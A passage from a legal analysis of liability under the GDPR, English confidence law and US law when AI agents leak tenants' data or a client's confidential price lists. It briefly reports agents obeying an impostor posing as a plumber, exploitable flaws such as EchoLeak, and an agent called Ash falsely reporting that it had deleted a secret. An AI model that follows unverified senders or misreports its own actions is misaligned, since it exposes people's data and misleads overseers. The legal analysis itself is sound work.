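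However, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, so the tenant doesn't have to find out how the property company configured its agent. A national court first identifies the risks, including how likely and how serious they were, and then examines whether the measures the controller actually put in place were appropriate to them.

The company would be in a weak position if its only safeguard was an instruction telling the agent to obey only staff. Shapira and colleagues explain that a model cannot reliably verify who is giving an order. Akerman recommends checking identity outside the agent and using separate software to scan what the agent sends.

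Such a scan would be easy to build for PPS numbers, which have seven digits and one or two letters. It would have blocked the bank details only if someone had included them in the scan, and it might have missed the doctor's letter. A rule allowing the agent to send attachments and copied emails only to addresses already on file would have covered all three. Because that rule would be little burden, the company would struggle to justify not having it.

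The tenant might avoid the argument about security by claiming that the disclosure was itself unlawful. Hackers took the Bulgarian data, but the property company's own software sent the tenant's data to a stranger, and the company had no lawful basis for doing so. The argument has some force, but it would make every misdirected email an infringement. In C-687/21 (2024), shop staff had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person, and the Court again held that the mistake alone did not prove that the shop's measures were inadequate. A tenant would do well to use both arguments and prepare mainly for the one about security.

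### Reporting the breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure, among other things. This definition can cover the email to the supposed plumber, even though the agent was allowed to open every message it sent.

Under Article 33, the company must tell the regulator, here Ireland's Data Protection Commission, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A vendor that discovers the leak must tell the company without undue delay. Article 34 requires the company to tell the tenants as well if the risk to them is high, as it surely is when a stranger has their bank details and identity numbers.

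The company may have trouble noticing the disclosure. Akerman points out that no alarm goes off when an agent uses access it is supposed to have. The agent's own report may also be wrong. In the experiment, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the email was still in the mailbox. If an employee finds the 18 emails in the log on Friday afternoon, the company has until Monday afternoon. If nobody looks at the log for a month, the deadline might not start, but the failure to look would be evidence of poor security.

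The European Commission wants to relax these rules through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it proposed in November 2025. The deadline for telling the regulator would become 96 hours, and companies would have to report only where a high risk was likely, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The property company would still have to report, but it would have until Tuesday. A company whose agent had leaked only a list of senders and subject lines, as Ash first did, might not have to.

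The change is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want each country to have its own portal for reporting incidents, instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed. Talks with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. The GDPR changes were still only planned on 17 November, according to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026). A company that discovers a leak in early December 2026 should therefore work to the 72-hour deadline. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same deadline, which the EU's package would not change.

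### What counts as damage

Article 82 lets the tenants claim compensation, but a leak alone does not entitle them to it. In the leading case, C-300/21 (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political views, and it classed one man as probably favouring a particular party. The postal service had not shared the prediction, but the man was upset and offended, and claimed €1,000.

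The Court of Justice held that compensation requires proof of damage, not just an infringement. But it rejected the Austrian rule that only reasonably serious distress counts, and left national courts to set the amount.

Seven months later, in the Bulgarian case, the Court accepted that fear of misuse can itself be damage, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded. The tenant whose bank details went to a man who lied about being a plumber has good reason to worry. She would have a much weaker claim if the recipient were a real plumber who deleted the message without reading it. In the case about the shop papers, the Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough where the recipient never learned what the documents contained.

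English law is similar. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that officers could claim for a well-founded fear of misuse without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes.

Awards are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for the loss of control alone over data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. An Irish court awarded €2,000 in 2023 to a factory worker who suffered anxiety and lost sleep after managers showed colleagues security-camera footage of him. At those rates, the nine tenants would receive between €900 and €18,000 in total. Anyone who lost money to fraud could also claim that loss.

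If the vendor's failings also contributed to the leak, each tenant could recover the full amount from either company under Article 82(4). The company that paid could then recover the other's share. A liability cap in the vendor's contract cannot reduce what tenants receive, because they never agreed to it, but it may limit what the property company can recover from the vendor.

### An agent that ignores its instructions

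The property company will want to argue that it told the agent to deal only with staff and tenants, and that the agent did not follow that instruction. Under Article 82(3), a controller does not have to pay if it can show that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. In C-741/21, the Court considered a version of this defence involving a human employee.

A German lawyer told juris, a company that runs a legal database, to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him two advertising leaflets anyway, and another after he complained. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), juris argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions. The Court rejected this defence because, as Kliemt.blog's *Employers liable for employees’ GDPR errors* (2024) summarises, a controller must ensure that its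 employees follow its instructions and so cannot escape liability by pointing to an employee's mistake.

The ruling does not apply word for word to software, because an AI agent is not a person. Article 29, on which juris relied, concerns "any person" acting under the controller's authority, and Article 32(4) requires steps to control "any natural person" with access to the data. A company could argue that the Court's reasoning depends on an employer's power to train and discipline its staff, and that a small landlord has no comparable power over a model built in California.

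That argument should fail in most cases. If the agent is not a person acting under the company's authority, it is part of the means of processing, which the company chose and for which Articles 24 and 32 already make it responsible. It would be strange if a landlord gained a defence by replacing a clerk with a program that made the same mistake. The landlord cannot retrain the model, but it can decide which folders the agent may open and which addresses it may write to.

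Under the two rulings, a careful company can still defend itself against some claims. The lawyer had a right to stop the marketing, so every leaflet was an infringement, however good the company's system was. The case would be nearly identical if the property company's agent sent advertising to a tenant who had objected. But in a claim based on poor security, a court must decide whether the security measures were appropriate. A company that proves they were has not infringed Article 32, so it does not need the excuse that the Court rejected.

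A flaw like EchoLeak might leave a tenant without a remedy. Suppose the landlord had restricted the agent sensibly and followed the vendor's advice, and an attacker then used a flaw that nobody had known about. The landlord could argue that nothing it did or failed to do caused the leak. The vendor, as a processor, is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or went outside the landlord's lawful instructions. If the vendor can also show that its security was appropriate, neither company has to pay.

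### Fines and regulators' guidance

A regulator can fine the company whether or not any tenant suffers damage, and the money does not go to the tenants. Article 83 caps the fine at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on security measures, breach reports or contracts with processors. The cap rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the basic principles, including the security principle in Article 5. A landlord with 300 flats would pay far less, since a fine must be proportionate.

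The regulator must show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, as the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). It does not have to identify an employee who was at fault or prove that the managers knew. This matters for AI agents because there may be no employee who decided to send the email.

On the same day, in a Lithuanian case about a Covid app, the Court held that a controller can be fined for what its processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted in a way the controller cannot reasonably be taken to have agreed to. The property company might argue that it never agreed to send tenants' details to strangers. But the vendor was only running the agent that the company had connected to its mailbox, so the exception fits much better where a vendor has secretly used the emails for its own purposes.

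The UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. Spain's data-protection agency issued guidance in February 2026 that also places responsibility on the organisation rather than the software. Neither document changes the law, but a company that has ignored them will find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate.

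No European regulator appears to have announced a fine for a disclosure by an AI agent. The nearest example may be a human mistake in 2023, when the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet whose hidden sheet listed its entire workforce of more than 9,000. The Information Commissioner fined the police service £750,000. Like Jarvis, the staff released a whole document without removing the sensitive part. The Commissioner found that simple procedures could have prevented the leak, and a regulator could easily say the same about an agent whose outgoing mail isn't checked.

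### Claims in the United States

If the landlord were in Austin, where the fictional Danny lives, no general federal equivalent of the GDPR would apply. Every US state requires businesses to tell people about certain data breaches, but these laws usually cover a narrower range of data than the GDPR does, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

Texas requires notice within 60 days of an "unauthorized acquisition" of such data that compromises its security. The supposed plumber had no right to the tenants' numbers, so his getting them should qualify, even though the agent was authorised to access them. The statute exempts an employee or agent who acquires data in good faith for the business, unless that person discloses the data without authorisation. This exemption would be little help to the landlord, even if a court counted software as an agent.

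Late notice can cost the landlord up to $100 per person per day, with a limit of $250,000 per breach. For nine tenants and a 20-day delay, the maximum would be $18,000. The state's attorney general brings that claim, and the tenants receive none of the money.

A tenant who wants compensation will usually plead negligence. American courts disagree about whether a business owes people a duty to protect their data when the harm is purely financial. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that an employer did owe this duty to employees whose data it had collected and stored on a computer connected to the internet. The landlord also required data from its tenants, but Texas courts do not have to follow that decision.

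In a federal court, the tenant must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses to claim damages. It held that the other 6,332 lacked standing because a risk of future harm that had not materialised was not enough.

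The tenant can argue that she is like the people whose reports were sent out, because a stranger received her details. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit held that a former employee whose name and Social Security number had been obtained by hackers had standing to sue, partly because the exposure resembled an established privacy claim. Other federal courts have required clearer signs of misuse. The result may therefore depend on where she sues and what the recipient did with the data.

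| What happened to the data | EU claim under Article 82, if there was an infringement | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient deleted it unread | Probably no damage | Probably no standing |
| The recipient read it but has not misused it | Distress or a well-founded fear can be enough | Courts disagree |
| Somebody used it to borrow money in the tenant's name | Financial loss and distress | Standing, but the tenant must still prove her claim |

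State courts do not have to apply the federal standing rule, and some hear cases that federal courts would dismiss. California also lets consumers claim damages set by statute, currently about $107 to $799 each, when a larger business's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft or unauthorised disclosure of certain unencrypted data. They do not have to prove a financial loss. Nine tenants could claim at most about $7,200 in total, so few lawyers would be interested in the case. If the same agent had access to the records of 100,000 people and leaked them all, the total would be $10.7 million to $79.9 million.

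## Confidential business information disclosed by agents

For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential to prevent it from using them. Data-protection law covers such emails only where they contain information about people. A company whose prices or designs leak has to rely on its contracts, the law of confidence and trade-secret law. The strength of its claim depends heavily on who saw the material.

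### Who saw the emails

Microsoft lets a company create a rule that stops Copilot from using any file or email with a chosen label. The rule failed for emails in the drafts and sent items folders. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February, blamed a "code issue" and began sending out a fix within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. A week later, Microsoft said the fault had begun on 21 January. The fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February.

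Microsoft told the trade site ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot had drawn on emails in the user's own folders that the user had written (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that those folders presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages. The user could already read those messages too. On Microsoft's account, nobody new saw the confidential information, so a claim for its disclosure would probably fail.

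Some organisations have rewritten their confidentiality agreements to deal with AI, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*. If an engineering firm promises a client that no AI system will process its drawings, and Copilot then summarises an email about them, the firm has broken its promise even if nobody new reads the email. But the client would struggle to show any loss.

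Disclosing confidential information to the wrong colleague can create liability even if the information stays within the company. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed faulty advice from an internal AI agent and exposed company and user data for about two hours to staff who should not have had access. Meta said the data did not leave the company (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*). Employees owe their employer a duty of confidence, so a leak of this kind seldom destroys a secret. But if a client's agreement restricts its information to staff who need it, the client can claim for breach.

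Disclosure to an outsider can do lasting damage, particularly if the outsider is a competitor.

### The wrong price list

Suppose a printing company in Leeds produces trade price lists for a paint manufacturer. The file shows the discount the manufacturer gives each of its 60 customers, all builders' merchants. A rival paint company asks the printer to quote for a similar job, and the printer's sales manager tells an AI agent to prepare the quotation. The agent searches the shared files, finds the earlier job and attaches the manufacturer's list as a sample of the printer's work.

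The manufacturer's simplest claim is for breach of a confidentiality agreement, if the printer signed one. Many such agreements prohibit disclosure outright, so the manufacturer needs to prove only that the list went out, whether a clerk or an agent sent it. An agreement to take "reasonable care" of the information is weaker, because the manufacturer must show that the printer was careless.

Without an agreement, the manufacturer can sue under English law for breach of confidence. In *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1968), the designer of a moped engine had discussed it with a company that then broke off talks and built its own engine. Mr Justice Megarry refused the designer an interim injunction, but his three requirements are still the usual starting point. The information must be confidential in nature, the owner must have shared it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and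 the recipient must have used it without permission, to the owner's detriment. A printer that is sent a list of private discounts to print should realise that the list is confidential.

Lack of intent is a poor defence for the printer, because English courts have held people liable for using confidential information unconsciously. *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) offers a better one. The High Court struck out a breach of confidence claim against a retailer whose customer records hackers had stolen, because the retailer had failed to prevent a disclosure but had not made one itself. That reasoning might protect the printer if an intruder had taken the list, but it is hard to apply when the printer's own software emailed the list to a competitor.

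The third claim is under trade-secret law. The UK's 2018 regulations, which implement an EU directive, define a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The US test under the Defend Trade Secrets Act is similar, and Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) lists pricing strategies among the information that can qualify.

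A claimant should still identify the secret precisely. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) describes how a US federal appeals court rejected a claim by Sysco, which had listed "pricing" alongside its technical, financial and customer information. The court thought this suggested that nearly the whole business was a trade secret. The paint manufacturer should identify the one file containing its 60 merchants' discounts. Each merchant knows only its own discount, and a collection can be secret even if outsiders know parts of it.

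### What the manufacturer can recover from the printer

None of these claims fails merely because the loss is purely financial, as a negligence claim can. The difficulty is proving how much the leak cost.

Suppose one merchant buys £400,000 of paint a year, on which the manufacturer makes £60,000. Two weeks after the leak, the rival offers the merchant the same quantity for £388,000. Matching that price would lose the manufacturer £12,000 a year, while refusing would lose it £60,000 a year if the merchant left. If the merchant left but would otherwise have stayed for two years on the old terms, the manufacturer would claim £120,000, and the printer would answer that the manufacturer could have kept the account for £24,000. English courts do not compensate a loss that the claimant could reasonably have avoided, so the manufacturer should have a reason for refusing, such as a fear that the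 other 59 merchants would demand the same cut.

The printer will also argue that the rival might have offered £388,000 anyway. One low offer is weak evidence that the rival used the list. But if the rival had undercut eleven merchants with different discounts by exactly 3% each, a judge would probably infer that it had used the list.

If lost sales are hard to trace, the manufacturer may be able to claim "negotiating damages", the fee it could reasonably have charged for releasing the printer from its promise. The UK Supreme Court restricted these damages in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), but gave confidentiality agreements as an example of where they can still apply. The court would have to estimate what a manufacturer would charge to let a competitor see its discounts, which might be a large sum.

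The printer could try to recover the loss from its agent's vendor, subject to any liability cap. Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises customers to negotiate access controls and approval steps into vendor contracts, but warns that a customer's own choice of permissions can contribute to the problem. The vendor would point out that the printer had let a quotation agent search every client's files.

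### Whether the rival may use the list

The rival may be liable if it uses the information, even though it did nothing wrong by opening the email. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), about a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up owes a duty of confidence, even though they never agreed to keep it secret. A sales manager who opens a competitor's file of private discounts is in much the same position. The manufacturer could ask a court for an injunction against using the file, and for either damages or the profits the rival had made from it.

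The rival's liability depends on what it knew. In *Vestergaard v Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a former employee was not liable for her new company's misuse of a secret, because she did not have the secret or know that anyone was using it. Someone who receives information innocently can become liable on learning that it is confidential, so the manufacturer should write to the rival the same day to say that it is.

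That rule is harder to apply if the rival has an agent of its own. Suppose nobody at the rival opened the attachment, but its purchasing agent read the quotation, stored the discounts, and passed them to a program that then lowered the rival's prices. A court could treat the rival as knowing what its agent had read, or could find that it knew nothing until the manufacturer's letter arrived. *Quoine* left the same choice open for mistakes. After the letter, the rival can't claim ignorance, but deleting the email may not be enough. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* points out that an agent's memory can retain customer details and trade secrets and influence later tasks.

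The US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly covers accidental disclosure. A recipient that uses a trade secret misappropriates it if, before materially changing its position, the recipient knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and had reached it by accident or mistake. A rival that innocently signed a year's contracts at the new prices before learning of the error would have a good defence for those contracts.

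The owner must also connect the recipient to the misuse. xAI sued OpenAI in California over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. The judge dismissed the first complaint because xAI had not sufficiently tied OpenAI to what those employees did. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* later dismissed an amended version without letting xAI try again. The paint manufacturer has an easier start because an email proves that the rival received the list, but the manufacturer must still prove that the rival used it.

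### Whether the secret survives

In England, information sent in a single mistaken email usually remains confidential, because a recipient who recognises that it is confidential must keep it so. Whether it stays confidential after that depends on how widely it spreads.

| What happened to the list | Is it still secret? | What the manufacturer can realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deleted it unread | Yes | Written confirmation of the deletion |
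| The rival read it and kept it | Yes, against everyone else | An injunction, with damages or the rival's profits |
| The rival sent it to several merchants | Doubtful | Damages, and perhaps an order against further copying |
| Somebody posted it online and competitors found it | No | Damages only, in most cases |

Prices also go out of date. If the manufacturer changes its discounts every January, a list leaked in December has little value left to protect, and a court is unlikely to bar the rival from using it for longer than it gives the rival an advantage.

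### Material that companies give to AI providers

Even an agent that works as intended may send a company's files to the agent's vendor and the model's developer. If sharing files this way ended trade secret protection, nearly every company that uses an agent would risk losing it.

In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a trade-secret claim against OpenAI involving its consumer product ChatGPT (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*). Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed by using ChatGPT. The court reasoned that she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that owed her no duty of confidentiality, and that she had described no steps to keep them secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*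 (2026) calls it the first decision to directly address whether sharing information with a generative AI tool forfeits trade-secret protection.

Ropes & Gray link the ruling to *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 decision in New York that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI service were not confidential. That case concerned legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court. The judge relied on the provider's right to share users' data with third parties, according to Mondaq's *The AI Knows Too Much*, so the reasoning may also apply outside privilege. But Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court upheld privilege for a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute.

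The English authority is broader and less convincing. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a decision about lawyers who had cited non-existent cases, the Upper Tribunal remarked that uploading client letters to an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that ChatGPT is proprietary, not open source. The public also cannot read what a user uploads there. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that lawyers should read the remark in light of what actually happens to an uploaded document. The American reasoning is sounder because it depends on whether the provider has promised to keep the material confidential.

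About two months before the Microsoft Copilot fault began, the judges named Copilot as a closed tool without these risks. The fault shows that a closed tool can fail to apply a customer's restrictions, but it does not prove the judges wrong, since according to Microsoft the emails did not become public.

Orders about evidence in American lawsuits make a similar distinction. One court allowed confidential material into AI tools only if the provider's contract barred training on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). Another required closed tools for all documents the parties exchanged (Smith, 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). These orders govern particular lawsuits and do not define a trade secret, but they suggest that a company has not given its secrets away if its agent runs on business terms that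 require confidentiality and bar training on its data. An employee who connects a free personal account to the same files may have given them away.

### Whether broad access is itself a failure

Suppose the paint manufacturer's own agent can open every folder in the company and leaks the paint formulas. A competitor that receives them argues that they were never trade secrets, because the manufacturer had not taken reasonable steps to protect them.

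The competitor's argument is plausible. Companies used to rely on the fact that few employees would spend days searching old folders. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, says that enterprise permissions relied on searching being tedious, but that agents "don't get frustrated or tired" (John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to open, but old links and forgotten group memberships often let them open far more than anyone intended. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot and publishes a guide to reducing it. A company that ignored the guide would struggle to argue that its arrangements were reasonable. Shumaker recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and requiring a person to approve any disclosure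 outside the company.

The manufacturer can answer that the law requires reasonable steps, not the best available ones. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a chemical plant under construction and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A US appeals court, applying Texas law, held that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the unfinished plant. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, warn of an arms race in which companies have to keep improving their protection and may spend too much on it. An agent that can read only one folder is also much less useful. And a company that lets 200 employees open a file has traditionally not lost its rights for that reason alone, provided they are all bound to secrecy.

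Sensible precautions can also fail. Companies that labelled their emails confidential before the Copilot fault had used the protection the product offered, so a bug in Microsoft's code should not count against them. If they had read the alert of 3 February and still left their most valuable secrets where Copilot could access them, that decision would count against them.

The manufacturer has the better argument if its agent can only read files and show them to staff who are already entitled to them. Its position is much weaker if the agent can also email strangers without any check, because a single mistake could then send a formula outside the company. A court should therefore consider what the agent could open, what it could send, and to whom. Blocking a sales agent's access to formulas takes little effort, whereas checking every internal search would take a great deal.

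The rival has a weaker argument in the printer's case, because the secret belonged to the paint manufacturer and the printer chose the agent's permissions. The manufacturer protected the secret by marking the file, obtaining a promise of confidentiality and picking a reputable printer. The UK definition refers to steps by the person "lawfully in control" of the information, so the rival could argue that this means the printer. That reading would let a careless supplier destroy its customer's rights, so a court would probably reject it unless the manufacturer knew how the printer's agent worked and sent the list anyway.

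The dispute matters more in the United States than in England. An English owner that fails the reasonable-steps test can still sue for breach of confidence under *Coco*, which does not require reasonable steps. Most American states have adopted a uniform trade-secrets law that displaces many overlapping claims, so an American owner that fails the test may be left with only its confidentiality agreement, which does not bind a competitor that received the secret by accident and never signed it.
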